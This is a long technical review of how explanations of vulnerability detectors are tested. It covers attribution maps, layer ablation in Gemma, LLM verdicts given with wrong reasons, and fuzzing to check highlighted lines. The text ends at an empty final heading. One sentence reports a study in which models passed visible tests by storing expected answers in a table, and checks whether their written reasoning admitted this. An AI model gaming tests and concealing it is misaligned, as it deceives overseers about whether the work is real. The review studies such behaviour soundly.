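The best-supported explanation is that detectors rely on spurious features. Changes to names, calls that never run and impossible conditions all alter predictions without affecting the vulnerability, and most repairs don't change the prediction even though they remove the vulnerability. These results come from changing the code and rerunning the detector, so they don't depend on any attribution method being right.

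Wrong labels are also a serious problem in BigVul and could by themselves account for much of the low overlap there. They can't be the only problem, because highlights also missed the relevant lines in SARD, where the faults are known. Misreporting must also explain some of the results, since different methods covered very different shares of the fixing lines for the same detector. But LIME's results show that a method can find tokens with a large effect on the prediction and still miss the vulnerability.

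The evidence is weakest on whether misplaced highlights mark context that the detector needs. The overlap between highlights and dangerous operations has no random baseline, and the list of operations would leave out context such as the declaration `char name[32]`. Because these detectors respond to so few repairs, it seems unlikely that most misplaced highlights reflect correct use of context, but some may.

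None of these experiments can explain a particular highlight. Rahman et al. and Das et al. measured changes in predictions but did not compare them with attribution maps, so it is unknown whether the names that caused CodeBERT's wrong predictions would have been the darkest tokens on its maps. A high score for `log_debug` could come from a spurious feature, a leaked gradient or a badly chosen baseline. To find out which, someone would have to change that call and rerun the detector that flagged it.

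## Do language-model detectors offer better causal evidence?

A programmer can ask a large language model whether a function is vulnerable and why. The written answer can name a missing check or an unsafe caller, which highlighted lines can't do. But models often give the wrong reason for a correct verdict, and even a correct reason may have had no effect on the verdict. Causal evidence still comes from changing the input or something inside the network and running the model again.

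Unlike LineVul and similar small detectors, a large language model needs no training on labelled functions. It has learned to predict the next token in a huge amount of text and code, so it can write a verdict token by token when given a function and an instruction. It can also read far more than LineVul's 510 tokens of code. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allowed samples of up to 16,384 tokens and added the function's callers, type definitions and global variables. For `read_name`, that context could show whether the callers check `len`.

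### Gradients for a model that writes its answer

The gradient methods still work if we explain one token at a time. For a verdict, the natural output to explain is the logit for "vulnerable" minus the logit for "safe" at the position where the model writes one or the other. But everything the model wrote earlier is also part of its input, so if it writes "line 5 copies without a length check" before its verdict, those words receive scores too.

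In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) used Integrated Gradients to measure how much this matters on 120 short factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute score and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Nguyen warns against the "self-attribution fallacy" of concluding from such scores that the prompt mattered little, since the prompt may have shaped the earlier tokens. Holding those tokens fixed and scoring only the prompt changed about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens. For a detector, scoring only the prompt in this way would measure the code's direct influence on the verdict but leave out any influence that passes through the written reasons.

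Completeness is also less dependable. Some language models send each token through a few of many "expert" subnetworks, and the choice of experts can change abruptly along the path from baseline to input. In one such model, Nguyen found that the scores missed the correct total by a median of 47% even with 200 steps. Holding the choice of experts constant reduced the error to 17%. The rankings were still useful, since deleting tokens in order of score worked better than deleting them in random order for 91% of the outputs.

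The baseline problem is also worse for language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained to predict the next token never learn to treat padding or a zero embedding as missing information. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that Integrated Gradients gave too much weight to early tokens in a prompt and obscured the word that decided the answer.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to models that generate code. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP to score the prompts that ask a language model to design algorithms. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses a backward pass to trace influence through a model's internal features, and tries to infer from the result whether the generated code is correct. Neither paper examines a model's verdicts on code it is given.

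### Ablation and activation patching

Anyone with a model's weights can also intervene on its internal components. Ablation removes what one component, such as a layer, an attention head or a neuron, contributes to a prediction:

1. Run the model on a function and record the verdict.
2. Run it again, replacing the component's output with zeros or with its average over many functions.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the verdicts.

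If the verdict changes, it depended on the component's output, but the change doesn't show what the component contributed. The component may have carried information about the bug or helped the model process the question. If the verdict stays the same, another component may have done the same job, as with the OR detector. Unnatural replacement values can also disrupt the later layers, just as unnatural code can disrupt the whole model.

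Activation patching is a narrower test that needs two inputs differing in one respect, preferably with the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. For example, one version of `read_name` might have `if (len > 32) return -1;` before the copy, and the other `if (len > 99) return -1;`. Only the second can overflow the 32-byte array.

1. Run the model on the safe version and save its activations, the numbers that each component outputs.
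2. Run it on the vulnerable version and record the output.
3. Run the vulnerable version again, but at one layer and token position insert the saved activation from the safe version.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the output for the safe version.

If the logit difference is 2.0 for the vulnerable version, $-1.0$ for the safe one and 0.5 after patching, the patch has closed half of the gap:

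$$\frac{2.0 - 0.5}{2.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.5$$

This shows that the activation at that location carries some of the difference between 32 and 99, and that later layers use it. The conclusion holds for this pair of inputs. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to code, notes that results depend on the prompts, the contrast between them, the size of the patched component and the output metric.

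Patching every layer of a 26-layer model at 100 token positions takes 2,600 runs. A shortcut called attribution patching estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation:

$$\text{effect of patching } z \approx (z_{\text{safe}} - z_{\text{vuln}}) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}$$

This method applies gradient times input inside the network, so it can fail in the same way when the function is nonlinear. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends using it to find promising components and then checking those with exact patching.

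### Removing layers from Gemma

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) applied ablation to Gemma-2-2b, a language model with 2 billion parameters and 26 layers. They gave it 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, without training it further. For the ablations, they kept only the functions that the intact model had classified correctly, so baseline accuracy was 100%. They replaced the outputs of whole layers with their averages over the dataset, and set the outputs of single neurons and attention heads to zero.

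| Component removed | Vulnerable functions still called vulnerable | Safe functions still called safe |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Attention head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

These results show that the verdicts depend on the removed components, but not that those components matter more than others, because the study reports no comparison with randomly chosen ones. Removing 20 other neurons from layer 7, or removing a different layer, might have done similar damage.

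It is tempting to conclude from the layer 10 row that the layer recognises vulnerabilities, since without it the model missed four out of five but still got nearly all the safe functions right. The same numbers could arise if removing the layer simply made the model more inclined to answer "safe". Suppose that a model answers "vulnerable" when its score is above 0, and consider two ways in which an ablation could change its scores for ten functions:

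| | Scores of vulnerable functions | Scores of safe functions | Correct "vulnerable" | Correct "safe" | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 3.0 | −3.0, −2.0, −1.5, −1.0, −0.5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 25 of 25 |
| Every score falls by 2 | −1.6, −1.2, −0.8, −0.4, 1.0 | −5.0, −4.0, −3.5, −3.0, −2.5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 25 of 25 |
| Recognition is lost | −2.0, −1.2, −0.9, −0.3, 0.2 | −1.8, −1.0, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 25 |

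The last column counts the pairs of one vulnerable and one safe function in which the vulnerable one scores higher. After a uniform fall in scores, the model still ranks every vulnerable function above every safe one, and moving the threshold from 0 to $-2$ restores perfect accuracy. When recognition is lost, the order is close to random and no threshold helps. Each accuracy column has the same value in both cases.

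The reported percentages fit a sample of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If so, removing layer 10 changed the prediction for 67 of the vulnerable functions to "safe" and for only 7 of the safe functions to "vulnerable". Because those 7 moved the other way, the scores did not all shift by the same amount, but a general shift towards "safe" that varied between functions would explain both numbers. If the sample contains every function that the intact model classified correctly, that model recognised 35% of the vulnerable functions and 94% of the safe ones, so it already leaned towards "safe".

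Total loss of recognition does not fully explain the result either, because the model without layer 10 still called 19% of the vulnerable functions vulnerable, compared with 3% of the safe ones. However, this difference could come from how the functions were chosen. All the vulnerable functions in the sample started above the threshold and all the safe ones below it, so some difference would remain after any incomplete disturbance, even if the original answers had been lucky guesses. The result therefore shows that removing layer 10 shifted answers towards "safe", but not whether the model lost any ability to recognise vulnerabilities. Comparing how the model ranks all 472 functions by score, with and without the layer, would help to settle this.

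Removing layer 11 had a different effect. The model called about 78 of the 222 safe functions vulnerable but only 5 of the 83 vulnerable ones. A shift towards "safe" can't make the model call safe functions vulnerable, and pure guessing would flag both groups at the same rate. The ablation partly reversed the answers, so it did more than move a threshold. Other layers may push these functions towards the wrong answer, and layer 11 may normally outweigh them.

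Al Atiiq and colleagues interpret their results differently. Some attention heads focused more sharply on particular tokens in safe functions than in vulnerable ones, and they call these heads "safety detectors". They propose that the model answers "vulnerable" when these heads find no familiar safety pattern. If so, disabling a safety detector should make the model call more functions vulnerable. The last row of the first table shows the opposite for head 2 in layer 0, one of the top five "safety detectors". Without it, the model changed 38% of the vulnerable functions to "safe" and only 5% of the safe ones to "vulnerable". Sharper attention might instead reflect shorter functions, which have fewer tokens to spread attention over.

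They also describe an activation patching experiment, but instead of using matched pairs as in the procedure above, they inserted the average activation of safe functions into the runs on vulnerable ones. This changed over 45% of the answers at layer 14 and under 20% at layers 0 to 9. An average over safe functions contains everything that distinguishes them from vulnerable ones, including length, style and perhaps the tendency to answer "safe". The result shows that intervening at layer 14 can push the model towards "safe", but it doesn't show that the model represents the vulnerability there.

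Research on other models suggests that what a model recognizes can differ from its verdict. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) studied the activations of eight code models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. They found a direction by averaging the difference in activations between vulnerable functions and their fixed versions, then tested it on new pairs. In 87% to 88% of the pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along that direction. But a linear classifier that saw one function at a time ranked vulnerable functions above safe ones only about 65% of the time. The models' activations thus distinguish two versions of one function much better than they separate vulnerable functions in general from safe ones.

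Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may partly capture what code looks like before and after any edit. Length is an unlikely explanation for the 65% result, which barely changed after adjusting for it. A model also may not use the information that a classifier can read from its activations. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) studies encoding and use separately. It uses classifiers to find where a model encodes the safe–vulnerable distinction, and disables attention heads to find which ones cause the model to write insecure code.

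### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

A programmer without access to a model's weights may have only its written reasons as an explanation. Lu and colleagues compared such reasons from ten language models with causes that human experts had verified for 114 real vulnerabilities. The models also judged the patched versions. In 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%), the stated cause didn't match the verified one. In one case, `strncpy` read beyond the end of its source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified the function as vulnerable, but it described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice" and attributed the flaw to a later `sprintf`, so a programmer who followed its explanation would have repaired the wrong line.

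Newer models have similar problems. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 64 functions with a use-after-free bug and on their patched versions. Each model called both versions vulnerable in 33% to 58% of the pairs. A model that calls both versions vulnerable is right about the vulnerable one even if its reasoning is wrong.

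In a larger test, Hu and colleagues had six models record every allocation, release and access in a fixed format, which a program could check against the code and against the verdict. Each type of error was about as common in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones, differing by at most five percentage points. A correct verdict was therefore no sign of a sound record, though some of the errors may be mistakes in filling in the form rather than in the analysis.

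Both studies test whether the model's stated reasons are correct about the code, not whether those reasons caused its verdict. If Claude flagged the function because it contained `sprintf`, its explanation was wrong about the bug but right about the cause of the verdict. A model could also flag a function because of a familiar variable name and then explain the overflow flawlessly.

These models generate text from left to right, so reasons that follow a verdict can't have caused it. Reasons that come before the verdict may have caused it, but the model can still read the code directly while it generates the verdict, so the verdict may not depend on those reasons. One can test this by altering a step of the reasoning, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether the verdict changes. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes such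 edits, breaking the logic of a step while keeping its language fluent.

The written reasons may also omit something that influenced the model's output. In a code-repair experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), models learned to pass the visible tests by storing the expected answers in a table, and the researchers measured how often the written reasoning mentioned this. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* that non-code context can change a language model's verdict on identical code.

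### A detector, a localizer and an explainer in sequence

Some tools divide the work among several models. *X-LocVul* audits a chain of three models. A detector labels the function and predicts its type of weakness, a second model generates the vulnerable line, and a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) explains the problem. The explainer receives the function and the outputs of the earlier steps, but nothing about how the detector computed its label. It can describe the bug, but it can only infer from the code what caused the detector to flag it.

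Each link had a problem. Training the detector to predict weakness types seemed to help it find vulnerabilities, but training it on randomly shuffled types worked just as well (an F1 of 8.2%, against 7.7% with the true types), so any benefit did not come from what the types mean. When the second model generated vulnerable lines, 91% of them matched no line in the function exactly. The system therefore replaced each with the most similar real line, which was the recorded vulnerable line in 84% of cases. This ensures that the highlighted line exists, but a reader cannot tell whether the model originally generated that line or an invented one.

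For the explanations, two raters compared four versions for each of 50 vulnerable functions. The first three scores run from 1 to 5:

| Information given to the explainer | Support from the code | Correct root cause | Correct weakness type | Explanations with unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 2.27 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 90% |
| Function and predicted line | 3.42 | 1.34 | 1.72 | 90% |
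| Function, predicted line and predicted type | 3.51 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 86% |
| Function, true line and true type | 4.43 | 1.86 | 3.70 | 87% |

Giving the explainer a predicted line made its explanations look better supported without making them any better at identifying the root cause. Even when the explainer was given the true line and type, 87% of its explanations contained unsupported claims. The explainer is tiny by current standards, so a stronger model might do much better, but it would have no more information about the detector's computations.

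The audit also includes a real case in which a detector's results with a fixed threshold understated its ability. On later code, the detector still ranked a vulnerable function above a safe one 78% of the time, but it found no vulnerabilities with the threshold chosen on earlier data.

### Explanations that come before the verdict

An explanation can be a cause of a detector's verdict if the detector reads it first. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called VulnLens that works this way. GPT-5.4 writes seven descriptions of each function, on subjects such as data flow, memory access and object lifetime, and is told not to judge whether the code is safe. A separate detector then reads the code and the descriptions. The detector is a 7-billion-parameter language model with fixed weights, plus a few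 added layers trained on 1,000 labelled functions.

A description in words can add information that has no tokens in the code. For example, a function in the emulator QEMU reads an array at an index without checking it, and the description notes that no visible check limits the index. The description is part of the detector's input, so an attribution method can score the tokens that mention the missing check.

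| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and explanations | 75.5% | 72.8% | 82.3% | 77.2% |
| Trained and tested on code only | 67.9% | 66.4% | 73.7% | 69.9% |
| Trained with explanations, tested without | 71.3% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 67.1% |
| Trained with explanations of the wrong functions | 62.0% | 59.8% | 75.6% | 66.8% |

The first two rows show the benefit of explanations, which raised F1 from 69.9% to 77.2%. In the third row, removing the explanations from a detector trained with them lowered F1 to 67.1%. Trad and colleagues caution that this detector was never trained to work without explanations, so the drop shows how much it relies on them, not how much they help. The drop does establish that the explanations cause some of the predictions, since removing them changed the output.

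The result in the third row is also less bad than it looks. Without explanations, the detector flagged about 193 of the 526 test functions instead of about 301. It missed more vulnerabilities but raised fewer false alarms, and it was more accurate than the detector trained on code alone. Much of the fall in F1 therefore comes from the detector labelling more functions "safe". F1 is also a poor measure here, because flagging all 526 functions would give an F1 of 67.2%.

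Explanations can be useful without being accurate. Two reviewers rated at least 97% of GPT-5.4's descriptions as fully correct, but only 58% and 66% of a smaller model's. Yet switching to the smaller model lowered the detector's F1 by less than one point. An explanation that helps one model also may not help another. When GPT-5.4 gave the verdict itself, adding its own descriptions to the prompt lowered its F1 from 59.2% to 53.8%.

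A detector can benefit from a description without using the facts that make the description a good explanation. It may have learned that phrases like "no visible check" are more common in descriptions of vulnerable functions, and use the wording as a proxy for vulnerability. GPT-5.4 also received each function's project and file name, so its descriptions could contain clues that the code-only detector did not have. One could test whether a sentence affects the verdict by changing "no visible check limits the index" to "a check limits the index", leaving the code and the other descriptions alone, and running the detector again. If the verdict changed, the sentence would be a cause of it.

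## How should a security tool use attribution scores?

The harm from a wrong attribution score depends on how people or programs use it. A data scientist who follows a misleading highlight while auditing a training set may lose an hour. If a build system uses the same scores to decide which functions can skip human review, an exploitable function can reach customers. The table lists five uses, starting with the one where a wrong score does the least harm.

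| Use | Harm from a wrong score | What the score must get right | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing training data | Wasted time, or the loss of a useful feature | What influences the detector | Change the data, retrain, and compare the detectors on one test set |
| Ordering lines for a reviewer | The reviewer reads harmless lines first | The order of the lines | Compare with random and simple rankings |
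| Choosing targets for testing | Bugs elsewhere get less testing | Which code is close to a real fault | Spend equal time testing random lines |
| Explaining an alert | A wrong repair, or belief in a false alarm | What caused the prediction | Edit the code and rerun the detector |
| Blocking or clearing code | Exploitable code ships, or safe code is held up | Whether the code is safe, which no attribution score measures | Test the program itself |

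### Auditing training data

In an audit, a score only has to reflect correctly how the detector makes its predictions. Highlights on harmless code are useful because they may reveal a spurious feature. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019), researchers applied Integrated Gradients to VulDeePecker, an early neural detector, and found many highlights on semicolons, brackets and equality signs. They took this as a sign that the detector had overfitted, or learned quirks of its training examples, and suggested cleaning the data. A similar audit led Al Debeyan and colleagues to clean the BigVul dataset.

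The main risk is removing a feature just because the attribution method highlighted it. The feature could be a suppressor, in which case the detector gets worse without it. An auditor should retrain the detector without the feature and test the old and new versions on the same functions.

The people who maintain a detector may have more use for attribution scores than those who handle its alerts. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) gave a team of security analysts a tool that ranked the features behind a malware classifier's predictions. The analysts rarely opened it. The three people who maintained the model were more interested, because part of their job was to find wrong predictions and add those cases to the training set. They also wanted to see the model's confidence, which the tool did not show.

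### Ordering lines for a reviewer

A reviewer who will read the whole function anyway loses little if the scores give a bad reading order. The sizes and signs of the scores don't matter for this use, but the ranking should at least be better than one made without a neural network.

Researchers often measure rankings by top-10 accuracy, the share of vulnerable functions with at least one ground-truth line among the first ten. Random rankings can do well on this measure. In a 20-line function with two ground-truth lines, a random order fails only if both lines land in the bottom half, so it succeeds with probability

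$$1 - \frac{10}{20}\cdot\frac{9}{19} \approx 0.76$$

In a 100-line function with seven ground-truth lines, ten lines chosen at random have a 0.53 probability of including at least one of the seven. A top-10 accuracy of 70% could therefore be good or poor, depending on how long the functions are and how many ground-truth lines they contain.

An alternative is to train a separate model to find the lines. *LocVul* (Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues, 2026) uses CodeT5, a sequence-to-sequence model, which takes a function that a detector has flagged and generates the lines it predicts are vulnerable. If a generated line isn't in the function, the system replaces it with the most similar line that is, as in *X-LocVul*. The reviewer gets these lines first, then the others in their original order.

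They compared this system with a ranking by attention weights, which had beaten Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and plain gradients at finding lines in the original LineVul study. The results are averages over ten runs on BigVul, except for the number of harmless lines, which is a median:

| | LocVul | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a ground-truth line in the first ten | 82.8% | 71.4% |
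| Average of 1 ÷ (position of the first ground-truth line) | 0.794 | 0.436 |
| Harmless lines before the first ground-truth line | 0 | 2 |
| Ground-truth lines found by reading 1% of all the code | 29.8% | 28.6% |

For about 60% of the vulnerable functions, the generated lines matched the ground truth exactly. A short list of lines can also help a reviewer decide where to stop reading, unlike a ranking of the whole function. But a reviewer with time for only 1% of the code would find hardly more vulnerable lines this way than by using attention scores.

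CodeT5 had an advantage because it was trained on ground-truth lines, while the attention weights came from a detector trained only on labels for whole functions. The experiment shows that a model can learn which lines BigVul marks, including those it marks wrongly. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues also removed vulnerable functions with incomplete line labels, probably including many whose fix only added code, as with `read_name`. Like the explainer in *X-LocVul*, CodeT5 has no information about why the detector flagged the function.

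### Choosing targets for testing

Testers can't examine every line with equal care, so highlights may help them decide where to start. Because testing can reveal real faults, testers can also use the results to evaluate the highlights.

Ganz, Rall and colleagues (2023), in *Hunting for Truth*, distinguish two properties of an explanation. *Suitability* is how interpretable it could be in practice, which they judge from the detector and the map alone. *Veracity* is how well the highlighted lines match the real vulnerability, so judging it requires evidence from outside the detector.

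Measures of suitability include fidelity, sparsity (how few lines the map marks) and robustness to noise. Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021) tested robustness in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery* by randomly removing connections from a graph of the code and checking how many of the most relevant nodes stayed the same. A map can do well on all these measures and still mark harmless code. For example, if a detector relies on `log_debug`, a short, stable map that marks `log_debug` is highly suitable but has no veracity.

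To measure veracity, the 2023 study used *fuzzing*, which runs a program on a large number of generated inputs and watches for crashes. A directed fuzzer favours inputs that bring execution closer to chosen lines. The procedure was:

1. Run the detector on a function and compute an attribution map.
2. Select the ten lines with the highest scores.
3. Direct the fuzzer towards those lines for one hour.
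4. Rerun each input that caused a crash in a debugger, with a breakpoint on every highlighted line.
5. Record how many breakpoints the run hits and how far they are from the crash.

The researchers compiled the programs with an address sanitizer, which stops a program when it makes certain illegal memory accesses that might otherwise go unnoticed. They repeated the experiments five times because fuzzing involves chance.

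They used three measures. The first is the number of distinct crashes divided by the number of distinct execution paths. The division matters because scattered targets make the fuzzer explore more code, which can produce more crashes unrelated to the highlights. The second is how often the crashing runs hit the highlighted lines, and the third is the distance from those hits to the crash. They define this distance as a number of executed statements but report it in seconds.

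### Three maps of one vulnerability

The main example is CVE-2016-1834, a vulnerability in the XML library Libxml2. One function counts the characters in a string, and another uses the count to join two strings. If the string is long enough, the counter overflows and becomes negative. The program then reserves too little memory, and `memcpy` writes past the end of it.

Three methods explained the same prediction by ReVeal, a graph-based detector. The table also includes LineVul's own attention map.

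| Line | What the code does | Highlighted by |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Adds one to the counter | SmoothGrad |
| 8 | Returns the count | SmoothGrad |
| 14 | Checks whether there is anything to append | LineVul |
| 23 | Stores the count as `size` | GradCAM, LineVul |
| 24–25 | Reject a negative `size` (added by the fix) | – |
| 26 | Reserves memory | GNNExplainer |
| 31 | Copies the second string and crashes | LineVul |
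| 32 | Writes the final zero | GradCAM |

The three attribution methods highlight no lines in common for ReVeal. SmoothGrad did better on fidelity, because ReVeal stopped flagging the code when lines 6 and 8, which SmoothGrad highlights, were removed, but not when GNNExplainer's line 26 was. Ganz and colleagues still prefer GNNExplainer's map in this example because line 26 runs shortly before the crash. They count lines 8 and 32 as false positives, and line 32 can't have contributed to the crash because the program crashes before reaching it.

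Closeness to the crash is a questionable measure of how well a line explains the bug. The count first goes wrong on line 6, and the researchers note that changing the type of number the counting function returns could also have fixed the bug. A programmer looking for the origin of the fault might learn more from line 6 than from line 26. The distance measure favours code near the symptom, which helps in reproducing a crash but can mislead someone trying to fix the bug.

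### Results by detector and method

The full study used three programs: Libxml2, Libming (a library for Flash files) and Giflib (a library for GIF images). It applied four explanation methods to two graph-based detectors, Devign and ReVeal. LineVul and VulDeeLocator supplied their own maps. (Devign here is the detector, not the dataset of the same name.)

The first three columns of results show how quickly crashes per path increased during the hour, fitted as $a\log(t)+b$. A higher $a$ is better. Where there are two numbers, the first is for Devign and the second for ReVeal.

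| Source of target lines | Libming | Libxml2 | Giflib | Breakpoint hits | Distance to crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 2.15 / 2.06 | 0.48 / 0.21 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 15.5% | 0.084 s |
| SmoothGrad | 2.14 / 2.16 | 0.26 / 0.25 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 11.1% | 0.077 s |
| PGExplainer | 2.00 / 2.04 | 0.23 / 0.37 | 0.54 / 0.70 | 10.0% | 0.088 s |
| GradCAM | 2.01 / 2.09 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.60 / 0.94 | 9.3% | 0.097 s |
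| LineVul | 2.12 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 10.0% | 0.084 s |
| VulDeeLocator | 2.10 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 10.5% | 0.094 s |
| Random lines | 1.98 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 8.2% | 0.124 s |
| CPPCheck (static analyser) | 1.54 | 0.19 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Flawfinder (static analyser) | 1.50 | 0.09 | 0.53 | – | – |
| No targets (undirected fuzzing) | 1.91 | 0.21 | 0.71 | – | – |

Every explanation method beat random lines on the last two measures, so the highlights contained information about the faults, but the advantage was often small. On Libxml2, five of the ten combinations of detector and method increased crashes no faster than random lines did. The random lines were a demanding baseline because they came from functions already known to contain bugs. Their good results suggest that choosing the right function accounts for much of the benefit.

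The researchers conclude that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which were designed for graphs, highlight vulnerabilities best. One of these two had the highest rate in four of the six comparisons on Devign and ReVeal, but no method had the highest rate in all six. A team with a different detector or program would have to repeat the test.

Fidelity was a poor predictor of veracity. GradCAM and SmoothGrad had the highest fidelity on ReVeal, yet GradCAM had the fewest breakpoint hits of the four methods, and its lines were the farthest from the crashes. The study's claim that the lines from both methods were unrelated to the vulnerabilities is too strong, because SmoothGrad's lines were closer to the crashes than those of any other method.

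The highlights may also have saved time. For six known vulnerabilities, directing the fuzzer at the lines SmoothGrad highlighted on Devign reproduced the crash 1.9 to 4.9 times as fast as undirected fuzzing. For a seventh, the directed fuzzer took three and a half hours, while the undirected fuzzer found nothing in 24 hours. But the comparison didn't include a fuzzer directed at random lines, so it's unclear how much of the speedup came from the highlights and how much from having targets in roughly the right place.

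### Why a crash tells us more than its absence

A crash near a highlighted line is strong evidence of a bug because some input made the code fail, whatever the detector had learned. The fault could still be unrelated to the highlighted line, so the next step is to repair the suspected bug and rerun the same input.

If no crash occurs, the fuzzer may have failed to find the right input. It may not have got past an earlier check, or the bug may leak data without causing a crash. The seventh vulnerability above took three and a half hours to reproduce, so a one-hour test would have missed it.

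Suppose that half of the highlighted functions are exploitable. In an hour, the fuzzer crashes 30% of the exploitable ones and, because of other faults, 1% of the rest. After a crash, the probability that a function is exploitable rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 97\%$$

After an hour without a crash it falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.70}{0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 41\%$$

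Testers could learn more from the absence of a crash if they used a better fuzzer or ran the test longer. They can estimate how much more by running the same test on code with known vulnerabilities and counting how many it misses.

### Explaining an alert

A tool should separate claims about the model ("the detector responded to line 4") from claims about the program ("line 5 can overflow the array") and link each claim to its evidence. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) reports that some generated explanations of static-analysis warnings presented false positives as real vulnerabilities. It attributes this to explaining a piece of code in isolation.

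Analysts may not notice such mistakes. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people who handle security alerts and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. A dark line on an attribution map can easily look like evidence to someone who doesn't know how the tool calculated it.

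Many analysts also have little use for detailed scores. The people Rastogi and colleagues interviewed rarely mentioned using graphs of feature contributions during urgent work, and preferred a short summary, some context and a next step. Log data from Nyre-Yu and colleagues, who studied the introduction of a new explanation tool, also suggest low use. Of 2,834 alerts, 17 led to further investigation. Analysts opened an existing explanation tool in two of the nine cases before the introduction, and the new tool in two of the eight cases after it. The researchers saw no improvement in decisions, but the sample was tiny and the new tool was outside the analysts' main dashboard.

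Showing several attribution maps may help developers but confuse analysts. *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) displayed SHAP and LIME highlights on Python files for a classifier that predicted whether the code implemented machine learning. SHAP sometimes marked a token as strong support for the prediction while LIME marked it as strong evidence against, which confused users. But one user asked whether the model should be relying on words like `def` and `print`, which is a good question for an audit. These were early impressions, not a formal evaluation.

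*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) recommends designing for appropriate trust, which means that users should rely less on a tool when it is likely to be wrong, so more trust isn't necessarily better. Reported trust can also differ from behaviour. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), participants reported the most trust when they saw the fullest explanations, but they rejected the AI's advice more often than when they saw moderate ones. The study wasn't designed to test whether explanations help people catch wrong advice, which would require showing both correct and incorrect advice at each level of explanation.

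There is little direct evidence on whether highlights help people find vulnerabilities. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) draws on an unpublished experiment in which students looked for vulnerabilities in code with or without highlights from VulDeePecker. The paper describes the experiment's design but does not report the effect of the highlights.

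An explanation is more useful when it includes something a developer can run. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compared a language model that gave only a verdict with one that also explained the bug and proposed a fix. They missed nearly the same share of buggy programs, 1.0% and 0.8% respectively, but the proposed fix gave developers an edit to run against their tests. However, among 100 programs with 10 buggy ones, the model that also gave explanations and fixes would wrongly reject about 5.3 correct programs instead of 3.3.

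### Blocking or clearing code automatically

An attribution map should never be the only basis for deciding whether code can ship. A high score on a dangerous call doesn't show that the call is unsafe. A low-scoring line can still be part of a vulnerability, because the detector may never have learned to recognise this kind of bug, its input may have been cut off before that line, or another line may have been enough to trigger the flag. If the vulnerability is a missing check, the map has no line to highlight.

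LocVul placed a ground-truth line among its ten top-ranked lines for 82.8% of vulnerable functions. If a tool cleared every function whose ten top-ranked lines were harmless, it would wrongly clear 172 of every 1,000 functions labeled vulnerable in BigVul, or 286 if it used the attention ranking instead.

Influence also differs from permission in AI agents. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the source of a legitimate value shifted a guardrail's influence signal in all 24 matched cases.

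Automatic clearing is especially risky because nobody reviews the code it wrongly clears. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), systems that suppress or prioritise alerts without showing their reasons can lead people to trust them too much or too little. Adding an attribution map would show a reason, but not whether the reason is good. It is safer to let scores move code up the review queue but never remove it. Teams should also send a random sample of low-priority code to human reviewers to estimate how many vulnerabilities that code contains.

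A build system should block code only on evidence that doesn't come from the detector, such as a failed security test. If it does block code on the detector's verdict, the team should measure the false-alarm rate on its own code and let a person override the decision. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) cites earlier studies that attribute the low use of machine learning in security operations to unreliable alarms and models that teams can't test adequately.

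### Checking a highlight in `read_name`

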